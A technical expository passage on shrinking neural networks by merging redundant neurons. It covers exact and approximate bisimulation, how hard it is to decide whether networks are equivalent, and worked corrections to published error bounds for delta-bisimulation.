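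Ressi and colleagues also considered removing a neuron whose weights are a positive linear combination of two other neurons' weights. The removal is exact only on inputs for which the weighted sums of those two neurons do not have opposite signs. This condition holds for g₃ above, but in most layers it fails on some inputs.

### Redundancy that comes from composing layers

In each case so far, the redundancy was visible within a single layer. Other redundancies appear only when two layers are considered together:

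h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 1), g₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 2), y = g₁ + g₂

Neither the two h neurons nor the two g neurons satisfy the conditions of bisimulation or lumping, yet g₁ and g₂ are equal on every input. For example, both are 2 at x = 3 and 0 for any x up to 1. The neuron h₂ starts to rise at x = −1, but g₂ stays at 0 until h₂ exceeds 2, so the point where h₂ starts to rise does not affect the output. Changing the bias of h₂ from 1 to 0 and that of g₂ from −2 to −1 therefore leaves y unchanged. After the change, h₂ duplicates h₁, and bisimulation merges both pairs.

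*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes this kind of shift in general for networks with two hidden layers and an output layer. Suppose every neuron in the second hidden layer has a positive weight from neuron j of the first, zero or negative weights from the other neurons, and a zero or negative bias. Then adding s to the bias of j and reducing each second-layer bias by s times that neuron's weight from j leaves the output unchanged, as long as s is not too far below zero.

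They then ask which networks have no freedom beyond reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Their answer covers networks whose first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input, and whose weights are generic, meaning free of exact coincidences such as zeros, duplicates and cancellations. In such a network, extra freedom exists only in three situations:

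- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it always outputs zero.
- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on and acts as a linear function.
- Every neuron in the second hidden layer hides the same neuron of the first.

Duplicate neurons occur only by coincidence, so bisimulation merges nothing in a generic network with separate inputs. If such a network has any redundancy, bisimulation cannot find it.

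Networks with random weights seldom have much extra freedom to change their weights without changing their function. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the formulas of Gegenfurtner and colleagues imply that between 99.0 and 99.5 percent of all weight settings, measured by volume, have no extra freedom. For the classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons that Boldi and colleagues tested, the exceptions make up less than one part in 10⁸⁸. A network without extra freedom also has no narrower equivalent of the same depth, because adding useless neurons with arbitrary incoming weights to the narrower network would give many unrelated networks of the original size with the same function. Training does not choose weights at random, so these figures don't show how much redundancy trained networks have, but they fit the finding of Boldi and colleagues that exact merging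 removed nothing.

The same analysis gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic networks of this shape are equivalent. The test uses the signs of the second-layer weights to find hidden and useless neurons. If no neuron is hidden, it matches the first-layer neurons of the two networks up to order and scale. It then compares where and how sharply the remaining layers bend, along with one of their linear pieces. If a neuron is hidden, the test matches the other first-layer neurons and solves for the shift s.

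Checking neighbouring layers in pairs can miss extra freedom in deeper networks. Suppose three layers compute h = ReLU(x), g = ReLU(1 − h) and k = ReLU(5 − g). If we look only at g and k, it seems that g could exceed 5 and switch k off. But h is never negative, so g never exceeds 1 and k is always on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use this type of construction to prove that a network can have extra freedom even when neither pair of consecutive layers has any.

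### How hard it is to decide equivalence

For ReLU networks in general, deciding equivalence takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers above one, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. If two networks differ, a pattern of active neurons on which they compute different linear functions is a short proof that they do. Proving that they agree is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and no polynomial-time method for that is known.

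For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can subtract one network from the other and add up the slope changes at each point where the difference may bend. In the opening example, ReLU(x) raises the slope by 1 at x = 0 and −ReLU(−x) lowers it by 1, so the changes cancel. The changes from the other two neurons also cancel, at x = −1. The difference is therefore a straight line, and its values at two points determine it.

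With a second hidden layer, a network can encode a logical formula. Take the formula "not x₁, and also x₁ or x₂", which is true only for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The construction of Stargalla and colleagues gives

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( T(x₁) + T(x₂) + 1/3 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) )

where T, itself a sum of four ReLU neurons, is zero at 0 and 1 and negative everywhere else. Each of the two subtracted terms is a penalty of 1 when its part of the formula is false. At (0, 1) both penalties are zero and f = 1/3. At the other three combinations of 0 and 1, at least one penalty applies and f = 0. The T terms stop inputs between 0 and 1 from giving a positive output when the formula has no solution. For a formula that can never be true, the network outputs zero on every input, so deciding whether it is equivalent to the zero network decides whether the formula has a solution.

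This result also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find the smallest equivalent network. Such a method would return a network without hidden neurons exactly when the formula had no solution, so it could be used to decide whether a formula has one. The coarsest bisimulation can be found in polynomial time, so under the same assumption, the reduced network it produces is not always the smallest equivalent one.

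The fast test of Gegenfurtner and colleagues is consistent with this because the hard networks fall outside its conditions. Encoding a formula with n variables takes more than 4n neurons in the first hidden layer but only n inputs. Adding unused inputs would meet the width condition, but their zero weights would not be generic. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the problem remains hard if only the condition on generic weights is dropped. They also give strong evidence, but not a proof, that it remains hard for wide networks with generic weights.

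Related problems are hard too. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers the problem of deciding whether some two-layer network computes the same function as a given three-layer one. Under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Allowing a tolerance does not remove the worst-case hardness. Lee (2026) proves in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that finding the fewest neurons that approximate a given function is NP-hard even with a single input. Lee's measure of error adds up the differences over all input values, whereas the output error e bounds the largest difference.

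### Equivalence on a restricted set of inputs

A verification property concerns only the inputs in a set X, so the two networks need to agree only there. This makes more reductions exact. A ReLU neuron is stable on X if it is always on or always off for inputs in X. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1 in this network:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2), c = ReLU(2x₁ + 3)

d = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2), k = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

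y = a + 2b + c − 4d + k

The sum inside d is at most −1, so d is always off and can go. The sums inside a, b and c are always positive, so these three neurons are linear on X, and their combined contribution to y is

(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 2(x₁ − x₂ + 2) + (2x₁ + 3) = 5x₁ − x₂ + 8

The expression 5x₁ − x₂ + 8 is at least 7 on X, so one always-on neuron can replace all three neurons. The reduced network is y = ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ + 8) + k, with two hidden neurons instead of five. On (1, 0.5) both networks give 13. On (3, 0), which lies outside X, the original gives 22 and the reduced network gives 26, because d is on at that point.

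In a deeper network, always-on neurons usually feed several neurons in the next layer, so one replacement may not be enough. Together they pass on a linear function of the previous layer, so an engineer never needs more replacements than the smaller of the previous and next layers' widths. If X is bounded, a large enough bias keeps each replacement on, and the next layer's biases can cancel its effect. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is linear on X and an engineer can merge it into the next layer.

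Interval propagation can identify stable neurons. If the interval for a neuron's weighted sum lies entirely above or below zero, the neuron is stable. The intervals may be too wide, so the method can miss a stable neuron, but it never marks an unstable one as stable. Identifying exactly which neurons are stable can take as much work as verification itself.

A verdict about the reduced network also applies to the original, and vice versa, but only for inputs in X. In local robustness, each image has its own X and so needs its own reduction. Smaller regions usually have more stable neurons, so more neurons can be removed. Removing stable neurons saves memory and arithmetic, but it does not reduce the number of cases a verifier has to split, because a verifier does not need to split on a neuron already shown to be always on or always off. Merging two unstable duplicates removes a neuron that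 a verifier might split on.

### What the narrower condition costs

Finding and checking a bisimulation takes little compute, and its guarantee covers every input and any activation function. However, it identifies neurons as equal only when their equality follows from equal biases and pre-sums.

A program can avoid much of this limitation by rescaling ReLU neurons, flipping the signs of tanh neurons to a standard form and deleting neurons with no effect on the output. These steps take polynomial time and don't restrict the inputs. Combined with bisimulation, they find three of the four redundancies described at the start. Finding linear combinations and shifts across layers takes more analysis, and no polynomial-time addition can find every redundancy unless P = NP.

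For trained networks, requiring exactness may matter more than the choice of method. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) looked for changes to the weights of the small language model SmolLM2-135M that would make its file compress better. Changes that kept the function exactly the same, such as reordering and rescaling, saved about 14 kilobytes from a compressed file of roughly 208 megabytes. Allowing small changes in the output saved about 43 megabytes, or about 3,000 times as much. This evidence is indirect, because Koike-Akino rewrote the weights without merging any neurons.

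## Delta-bisimulation: merging neurons that are nearly alike

Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicate neurons, so exact bisimulation usually leaves them unchanged. Delta-bisimulation also merges neurons whose biases and pre-sums differ by no more than a tolerance δ. Prabhakar took the idea from control theory, where researchers had already relaxed bisimulation to compare physical systems.

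### Approximate bisimulation of dynamical systems

An exact bisimulation between two dynamical systems requires their observations, meaning the outputs that someone can measure, to be identical at all times. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, consider this too strict for systems that interact with the physical world. Their approximate version relates a state p of one system to a state q of the other under two conditions:

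1. The observations at p and q are at most δ apart.
2. As in exact bisimulation, p and q can match each other's steps with steps to related states.

Each matched step ends in related states, so the first condition applies again after every step. If two systems start in related states, every run of one has a matching run of the other that stays within δ of it, however long the runs last.

Girard and Pappas give a small example in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*. In the first system, a quantity x₁ decays towards zero while a disturbance u, between 0 and 1, pushes it up, so x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + u. The second system has no disturbance, so x₂ changes at the rate −x₂. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ then changes at the rate −d + u. When d reaches 1, it can't increase further because u is at most 1, so two systems that start at most 1 apart stay at most 1 apart. They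 are approximately bisimilar with δ = 1, and an engineer can study the simpler one and allow for an error of up to 1.

### Prabhakar's definition for networks

In Prabhakar's version, δ limits differences in weights and biases rather than in behaviour. Neurons in the same group must still share an activation function, but their biases and their pre-sums from each group in the previous layer may each differ by up to δ.

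Checking a given partition still takes only one pass over the weights. For each group, a program finds the largest and smallest bias, and the largest and smallest pre-sum from each group in the previous layer, then checks that each pair differs by at most δ.

None of these conditions involves the values that the neurons produce. If two ReLU neurons each have a single incoming weight, and those weights differ by 0.2, the neurons' values differ by 0.2 when the input is 1 and by 20 when it is 100. The next layer can enlarge that difference. Girard and Pappas rule this out with their second condition, which has no counterpart in Prabhakar's definition.

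A network based on Prabhakar's example has one input, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

N(x) = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x)

It outputs 3x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Exact bisimulation merges nothing here because the three incoming weights differ. With δ = 0.2, the first two neurons can merge. The merged neuron has outgoing weight 1 + 1 = 2, as in the exact case, but its incoming weight depends on which member represents the group. For positive x, the two possible results are

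2 · ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(1.2x) = 2.8x

2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x) = 3.2x

The choice of representative changes the function here, unlike in exact bisimulation, and neither result equals 3x. Prabhakar therefore defines a finite set of reduced networks instead of a single one. This set can be very large, because each weight and bias of a merged neuron can come from a different member of the group. Merging three neurons that receive weights from ten groups means choosing ten weights and one bias, each from three candidates, which allows up to 3¹¹ = 177,147 versions of the merged neuron.

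### The error grows with the input

Both reduced networks differ from the original by 0.2x. At x = 1, the original outputs 3 and the reduced networks output 2.8 and 3.2. At x = 1,000, each reduced network is off by 200. The error grows with x, so no single output error e covers all inputs. For inputs from 0 to 1, e = 0.2 is enough, but for inputs from 0 to 100, e has to be 20. This is why Prabhakar's general error bound depends on the size of the input, and why a limit that a verifier proves for 2.8x may fail for the original.

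The growth is unlimited because the weights differ and ReLU has no upper limit. If only the biases differ, as in ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 0.2), merging the two neurons changes the output by at most 0.2 on any input. If N used tanh instead of ReLU, merging its first two neurons would change the output by less than 0.1 on any input, because both neurons level off at the same value.

Even on a fixed range of inputs, δ alone does not determine the error. Rescaling the three ReLU neurons by a factor of 10 gives another way to write N:

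N(x) = 10 · ReLU(0.08x) + 10 · ReLU(0.1x) + 10 · ReLU(0.12x)

The incoming weights are now at most 0.04 apart, so all three neurons can merge with δ = 0.2. The merged network computes 2.4x, 3x or 3.6x, an error of up to 0.6x. Rescaling in the other direction gives incoming weights of 8, 10 and 12, so none of the neurons can merge. The same function with the same δ can therefore end up with one, two or three hidden neurons, depending on how the weights are scaled.

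Lumping, which allows such rescaling, reduces N to 3 · ReLU(x) without error. A tolerance is useful when neurons are nearly, but not exactly, multiples of each other. For example, if the second neuron has a bias of 0.1 and the other biases are zero, delta-bisimulation can still merge that neuron but lumping can't.

### Why there is no coarsest partition

Nearness is not transitive. The weights 0.8 and 1 are within 0.2 of each other, and so are 1 and 1.2, but 0.8 and 1.2 are 0.4 apart. With equality, two neurons that each match a third also match each other, so neurons fall into groups without anyone having to choose.

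Ignoring this can produce very poor merges. For example, six ReLU neurons might have incoming weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each is near the next, but the first always outputs zero and the last passes on every positive input unchanged. A program that added a neuron to a group whenever it was near one existing member would merge all six. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) constructs a similar series of states in a Markov chain. Neighbouring states differ by only 1/n in their probability of moving to a certain state, but this probability is 0 for the first state and 1 for the last. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (Kiefer and Tang, 2021) shows that merging all states linked in this way can produce an error of at least n times the tolerance, for any n.

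Prabhakar's definition avoids such merges by comparing every pair of neurons in a group, but it can leave more than one way to group them. In N, the second neuron can join either the first or the third, and both partitions are delta-bisimulations with δ = 0.2. A partition coarser than both would put all three neurons in one group, which isn't allowed because the first and third are 0.4 apart. So N has no coarsest delta-bisimulation, and Prabhakar concludes that no unique minimal network exists. The smallest number of hidden neurons is still well defined (two in this case), but several different networks have that number.

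For N, both partitions happen to give the same two functions, 2.8x and 3.2x. If the third neuron's outgoing weight is 2 instead of 1, the original computes 4.2x for positive x. Merging the first two neurons then gives 4x or 4.4x, while merging the last two gives 3.8x or 4.4x.

The approximate bisimulations of Girard and Pappas do have a largest member for each δ, because the union of any number of them is also an approximate bisimulation: each related pair keeps its matching steps. But the union can relate one state to two others that are not close to each other, and merging cannot use such a relation because each neuron has to go into exactly one group. Spork and colleagues find the same difference for Markov chains, where a largest approximate bisimulation always exists if the relation need not be transitive, but may not exist if transitivity is required.

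### How merging in one layer affects the next

The single pass from front to back that finds the coarsest exact bisimulation no longer works once δ exceeds zero, because a merge in one layer can prevent one in the next. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are exact duplicates, and the next layer contains

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₂ = ReLU(1.2h₁ + 1.2h₂)

If h₁ and h₂ stay in separate groups, each pre-sum of g₁ differs from the corresponding pre-sum of g₂ by 0.2, so g₁ and g₂ can merge with δ = 0.2. If h₁ and h₂ merge first, the pre-sums become 2 and 2.4, which differ by 0.4, so g₁ and g₂ can no longer merge with δ = 0.2. Merging the duplicates h₁ and h₂ doesn't change any neuron's value, but it changes which neurons count as similar. Similarly, Spork and colleagues prove that, for transitive approximate bisimulation, two Markov chains can be exactly bisimilar even though only one of them is approximately bisimilar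 to a third.

The choice between equally large groups also affects which neurons can merge in the next layer. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the three hidden neurons of N, and let the next layer of a deeper network contain g₁ = ReLU(h₁) and g₂ = ReLU(h₂). If h₁ and h₂ merge, both g₁ and g₂ have a pre-sum of 1 from the merged group and 0 from {h₃}, so they can merge as well. If h₂ and h₃ merge instead, g₁ has a pre-sum of 1 from {h₁} and g₂ has 0, so g₁ and g₂ can't merge. A program that works layer by layer can't determine which choice is better until it reaches the next layer.

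Kiefer and Tang give a Markov chain in which a poor choice of which states to merge increases the error instead of the size. State s₃ is within the tolerance ε of both s₁ and s₂. Merging s₃ with s₂ produces an error of only ε, while merging it with s₁ produces an error of at least 1/4 + ε.

### Approximate M-fibrations

Boldi and colleagues, whose M-fibrations match exact bisimulation on weighted graphs, also define ε-approximate M-fibrations. These allow the totals of a node's incoming labels to differ from the labels in the smaller graph, as long as the differences for each original node add up to at most ε. Like δ, ε is a tolerance on weights, not a bound on the output error.

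The corresponding partition gives each group a centre, a list with one number for each group that connects into it. Every member's list of pre-sums must differ from the centre by at most ε in total. The centre supplies the merged neuron's incoming weights and doesn't have to match any member's list.

This differs from Prabhakar's definition in two ways. First, ε limits the distance from a member to the centre, while δ limits the distance between two members. In N, a centre of 1 lies within 0.2 of all three weights, so all three neurons can merge with ε = 0.2, whereas Prabhakar's definition would require δ = 0.4. The merged network, 3 · ReLU(x), computes the same function as N because the three neurons have equal outgoing weights and all switch on at x = 0. Averaging can cause an error when biases differ. For example, replacing ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x + 0.1) with 2 · ReLU(x) changes the output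 at x = 0 from 0.1 to 0.

Second, Boldi and colleagues add up the differences over all incoming groups, while Prabhakar limits each difference separately. When the differences are summed, merging neurons in one layer never increases the total difference between two neurons in the next. In the earlier example, merging the duplicates h₁ and h₂ leaves the total difference between g₁ and g₂ at 0.4.

The approximate form still has no coarsest partition. For ε from 0.1 to just under 0.2, N again has two partitions that each put its three hidden neurons into two groups, but merging all three is not allowed. Boldi and colleagues prove this with a four-node graph in which either of two pairs among three nodes can merge once ε reaches 0.1, but merging all three requires 0.2.

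### Finding a small partition

With a single input and no biases, a program can easily find the fewest groups for one hidden layer by sorting the weights and starting a new group whenever the next weight is more than δ above the smallest in the current group. For graphs in general, Boldi and colleagues conjecture that finding an approximate partition with the fewest groups is NP-hard.

Similar problems about Markov chains are known to be hard. Kiefer and Tang prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each state's transition probabilities by at most ε in total can make a chain reducible to k states. The problem is NP-hard even for k = 5. Spork and colleagues show that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a transitive approximate bisimulation relates two chains, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the bisimulation need not be transitive.

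For layered networks with separate inputs and outputs, finding the smallest reduced network is NP-hard because it includes a geometric covering problem as a special case. In a network with two inputs, one hidden layer without biases and one output, each hidden neuron's two incoming weights are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Under Prabhakar's conditions, neurons with the same activation function can form a group exactly when their points fit in a square with sides of length δ parallel to the axes. Finding the smallest reduced network therefore means covering all the points with as few of these squares as possible, and Fowler, Paterson and Tanimoto proved in 1981 that this covering problem is NP-complete. The same argument works for the condition of Boldi and colleagues, with the squares rotated by 45 degrees.

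Boldi and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best immediate choice without looking ahead. It starts with large groups and splits them in rounds. To split a group, it takes these steps:

1. Pick one node as a seed and collect all nodes in the group within 2ε of it.
2. Compute a centre for the collected nodes, such as their average.
3. While some node is more than ε from the centre, remove the farthest node other than the seed and recompute the centre.
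4. Add any remaining nodes within ε of the centre, and store the result as a new group.
5. Repeat with the nodes left over, using the one farthest from the previous seed as the next seed.

The algorithm then recomputes all pre-sums from the new groups and starts another round. It stops when a round leaves the number of groups unchanged. Every group in the result satisfies the tolerance, but there may be more groups than necessary.

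On the hidden layer of N with ε = 0.1, the result depends on which neuron the algorithm picks as the first seed. If it starts from the neuron with weight 0.8, it collects the weights 0.8 and 1, computes their centre as 0.9 and leaves 1.2 in its own group. If it starts from 1.2, it merges 1.2 with 1 and leaves 0.8 alone. If it starts from 1, it collects all three and has to remove either 0.8 or 1.2, which are equally far from the centre.

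The choice of centre can also affect the number of groups. Boldi and colleagues tested a five-node graph in which a single group is possible from ε = 12 upwards. With averages as centres, the algorithm returned three groups until ε reached 13.5. With the centre that minimises the largest distance to any member, it found the smallest partition for every ε.

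## How far the output can drift: the delta-bisimulation error bound

Two networks can be delta-bisimilar and still give very different outputs, because each layer can enlarge the small differences that δ permits. Prabhakar bounds the output error for a single layer in Lemma 3, then applies the lemma to all the layers in turn in Theorem 2. The approach works, but the published theorem has a misprint and a gap in its proof, and its bound is usually far above the true error.

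### The error from one layer

Suppose that, for a given input, the value of each merged neuron in layer i−1 is within eᵢ₋₁ of the value of every original neuron in its group. We call eᵢ₋₁ the inherited error, which Prabhakar writes as ε. We want to find the corresponding bound eᵢ for layer i.

Take an original neuron t in layer i and the merged neuron that replaces it. The merged neuron's weight from a group S may come from a different member of t's group, so it equals PreSumᵢ(S, t) + d(S), where d(S) lies between −δ and δ. In the same way, its bias is bᵢ(t) + c, with c between −δ and δ. If we subtract the weighted sum that t computes from the one that the merged neuron computes, most of the terms cancel and this remains:

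Σₛ Wᵢ(s, t) · (v̂(s) − v(s)) + Σ d(S) · v̂(S) + c

Here v(s) is the value of neuron s in the original network, v̂(s) is the value of the merged neuron that replaces s, and v̂(S) is the value of the merged neuron for the group S. Each part of the expression is a separate source of error:

- The first sum is the inherited error times the weights. It is at most n · w · eᵢ₋₁, where n is the number of original neurons in layer i−1 and w is the largest absolute weight into layer i.
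- The second sum is the pre-sum differences times the activations (the values that the neurons pass on). It is at most p · M · δ, where p is the number of groups in layer i−1 and M is the largest absolute value among the merged neurons.
- The last term is the bias difference, which is at most δ.

The activation function can stretch the total by at most its Lipschitz constant L, so

eᵢ = L · (n · w · eᵢ₋₁ + p · M · δ + δ)

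Lemma 3 has this form, except that Prabhakar takes M from the original network instead of the reduced one.

For the earlier example N(x) = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x), with δ = 0.2 and x = 1, merging the first two neurons changes the output by 0.2, but the formula gives a bound of 1.88, more than nine times the true error. The only input has value 1 and no error, so the formula gives 1 · 1 · 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for the hidden layer. The output neuron has three incoming weights of 1 from two groups, and the largest hidden value is 1.2, so the formula gives 3 · 0.4 + 2 · 1.2 · 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.88 for the output.

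The formula overestimates because it uses the limits instead of the actual differences. It includes a bias difference although all biases are zero, and a pre-sum difference for an output neuron that did not merge with anything. It also counts all three hidden neurons as off by 0.4, when only one is off, by 0.2. A program that tracked the actual difference for each neuron would get exactly 0.2.

### From one layer to the whole network

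Theorem 2 simplifies the calculation by using the largest n, p, w and L found in any layer. It also replaces M with Λ · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the largest absolute value among the inputs. Λ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the function from the input to any layer. With

a = L · n · w and b = L · (p · Λ · ‖x‖ + 1) · δ

the output error of a network with k layers after the input is at most

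e = ((2a)ᵏ − 1) · b / (2a − 1)

The formula comes from applying eᵢ = 2a · eᵢ₋₁ + b repeatedly, starting from e₀ = 0. The first layer gives b, the second gives 2ab + b, and the k-th gives b · (1 + 2a + … + (2a)ᵏ⁻¹), which is a geometric series with the sum above.

The factor 2 comes from how Prabhakar states Lemma 3. The lemma assumes that each merged value is within some bound of its members' values, and that the members' values are within the same bound of each other. Two members' values that are each within e of the merged value can be 2e apart, so the proof doubles the error before applying the lemma again.

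The published theorem has (2/a)ᵏ where it should have (2a)ᵏ. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) corrected this in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, assuming it was a typo. The printed version cannot be right because it gives a negative error whenever a is greater than 2.

The theorem is also stated for merged inputs whose values differ slightly, but the proof sets the starting error to zero and e has no term for such a difference. For example, if δ = 0, the formula gives e = 0 even when the reduced network receives a different input from the original. The bound therefore requires that inputs stay separate or that merged inputs have exactly equal values.

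### What the bound gives for a modest network

Take a network with four layers after the input, 100 neurons in each layer and no weight larger than 0.1. Let L, Λ and ‖x‖ all be 1, and count 100 groups per layer, which is the number at the input if nothing merges there. Then a = 10 and b = 101δ, and

e = (20⁴ − 1) / 19 · 101δ = 8,421 · 101δ ≈ 850,000δ

Guaranteeing an output error below 0.1 requires a δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.1 are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so this tolerance spans only about 16 of them. Two neurons in the first hidden layer would have to agree this closely on all 100 incoming weights before they could merge. In practice, such a small tolerance permits hardly any merges that exact bisimulation would not.

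Setting Λ to 1 is also optimistic. An engineer who can't compute Λ directly might multiply the limits for the four layers, which gives 10⁴. The bound then rises to about 8.4 billion times δ, and the tolerance has to shrink to about 10⁻¹¹.

### Why the proof fails when there are biases

Prabhakar replaces M with Λ · ‖x‖, arguing that no neuron's value can exceed this product. But a Lipschitz constant limits only the difference between two outputs, so it shows that a layer's values at x differ from its values at the zero input by at most Λ · ‖x‖. This limits the values themselves only if they are all zero at the zero input. Biases usually make them non-zero, and so does the sigmoid, which outputs 1/2 at zero.

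A small network with one large bias shows that the theorem itself can then be false:

h = ReLU(x + 1000), g₁ = ReLU(h), g₂ = ReLU(1.1h), y = g₁ + g₂

The weights of g₁ and g₂ differ by 0.1, so the two neurons can merge with δ = 0.1. At x = 0, h is 1,000 and the original network outputs 1,000 + 1,100 = 2,100. If g₁ represents the group, the reduced network outputs 2 · 1,000 = 2,000, so the error is 100.

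In the theorem, k = 3, the widest layer has two neurons and the largest weight is 1.1, so a = 2.2. Since ‖x‖ = 0, the term with Λ disappears and b is 0.1. The bound is (4.4³ − 1) · 0.1 / 3.4, or about 2.5. Raising the bias from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the true error to 100,000 but leaves the bound at 2.5. An engineer who relied on the theorem could therefore accept a badly wrong limit on the original network's output.

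### Repairing the bound

The one-layer derivation still works with biases, since it uses the neurons' actual values. Repairing the theorem takes three changes:

1. Instead of Λ · ‖x‖, let M be the largest absolute value that any neuron in layer i−1 of the original network reaches for inputs in X.
2. Add the inherited error to M. The derivation multiplies the pre-sum differences by the reduced network's values, which can exceed the original's by up to eᵢ₋₁.
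3. Drop the factor 2. The derivation compares each member with the merged neuron and never compares two members with each other.

The repaired rule is

eᵢ = L · (n · w · eᵢ₋₁ + p · (M + eᵢ₋₁) · δ + δ), with e₀ = 0

Each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by L · (n · w + p · δ) instead of 2 · L · n · w. The new factor is smaller whenever δ is below w, because there are never more groups than neurons.

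The comparison also shows that the original theorem's factor 2 makes up for the missing eᵢ₋₁ in the second change as long as δ is no larger than w. The theorem therefore holds for ReLU and tanh networks with separate inputs and no biases, since both functions output zero at zero.

In the example with the large bias, the repaired rule bounds the errors of the three layers at 0.1, 100.22 and 320.6. The last bound is valid, though about three times the true error of 100. Setting δ to zero in the layers where nothing merges reduces it to 200.2. For the network with 100 neurons per layer, if no neuron's value exceeds 1, the repaired bound is about 112,000δ. This allows a tolerance roughly eight times as large as before, though still only about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

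Interval propagation through the original network gives a safe value for M, but Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, warn that the intervals may grow exponentially with the number of layers. Solving two optimisation problems for each neuron, one for its smallest value and one for its largest, gives tighter intervals but takes more computation.

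Another option is to take M from the reduced network, as in the one-layer derivation. The inherited error then does not have to be added, and an engineer needs to bound only the smaller network's values. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) does the same for networks whose weights have been changed slightly, multiplying each change by the changed network's values. Burholz (2022), in *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth*, studies which networks can be approximated by deleting parts of a larger random one. Burholz's error bound, like the repaired one, uses the largest values that each layer actually reaches and multiplies the error by the weights of the later layers.

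### A bound based on the neurons' values

Chau and colleagues object that Prabhakar's bound covers only one input at a time and requires the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is hard to compute. Their bound starts from differences between the neurons' values on a set of inputs X instead of differences between weights.

It also applies to a more general kind of reduction, in which a linear combination of other neurons in the same layer replaces a neuron. Ordinary merging is the special case with one remaining neuron and coefficient 1. The bound is

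e = b · (1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a), with a = λ · (‖W‖ + η) and b = λ · ‖W‖ · ε

where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and ‖W‖ measures the size of the largest weight matrix. Here ε is the largest difference on X between a removed neuron's value and its replacement, with the earlier layers unchanged. The number η limits how strongly the replacements pass on errors from earlier layers.

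For N with inputs from 0 to 1, replacing the first hidden neuron with the second gives ε = 0.2, ‖W‖ = 3 and η = 1, so a = 4, b = 0.6 and the bound is 3. For the same merge at x = 1, Prabhakar's theorem gives about 11.5, and the true error is 0.2. If a multiple of one neuron can replace another, as in lumping, the bound falls to zero both here and in the large-bias example, where g₂ is exactly 1.1 · g₁. Biases cause no special problem because ε is computed from the neurons' values.

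Chau and colleagues describe their bound as better than the one based on bisimulation, but that is true only if ε is small enough. In the network with 100 neurons per layer, weights and biases that differ by δ can make two neurons' values differ by as much as 101δ. Setting ε to 101δ gives a bound of at least 1,100,000δ, even if η is zero, compared with 850,000δ from Prabhakar's theorem. The improvement has to come from measuring ε on real inputs, where many of the weight differences offset each other.

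The bound's main weakness as a guarantee is that Chau and colleagues usually compute ε from the neurons' values on a sample of training inputs, so it may not hold for other inputs. They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, after removing 30 percent of the neurons. For each neuron, they divided the error on test images by the largest error on the training images. The ratio was typically very small, but it exceeded 1 for some neurons and images, so the training maximum did not hold for every new image. To get a guarantee for a continuous set X, an engineer would have to bound ε over the whole set, for instance with a verifier.

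The proof also needs a correction. It defines η by summing the coefficients of the replacements, weighted by outgoing weights, before taking the absolute value, so coefficients with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a removed neuron z₃ always equals 10 · (z₁ − z₂) in the original network, and only z₃ feeds the output, with weight 1. The coefficients 10 and −10 sum to zero, so η = 0. If earlier merges raise z₁ by 0.1 and lower z₂ by 0.1, the replacement for z₃ is off by 2, but the one-layer lemma used to prove the theorem bounds the error by only 0.1.

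Taking absolute values before adding gives η = 20 and a valid limit of 2.1. The norm ‖W‖ must also be the largest total absolute weight entering any one neuron. Chau and colleagues write ‖W‖₁, which normally means the largest total absolute weight leaving any one neuron. Under that reading, the lemma's limit can be too low when errors from many removed neurons add up at a single output.

### Growth with depth

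In all these bounds, each layer multiplies the error it inherits by a factor a and then adds an error b of its own. If a is below 1, the total never exceeds b / (1 − a), however many layers there are. If a is above 1, the total after k layers grows roughly like aᵏ. With Prabhakar's measure and 100 neurons per layer, even without the factor 2, a is below 1 only if every weight is smaller than 0.01.

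Other ways of measuring the weights have the same problem. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) discusses a bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. These norms are rarely below 1, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes it loose.

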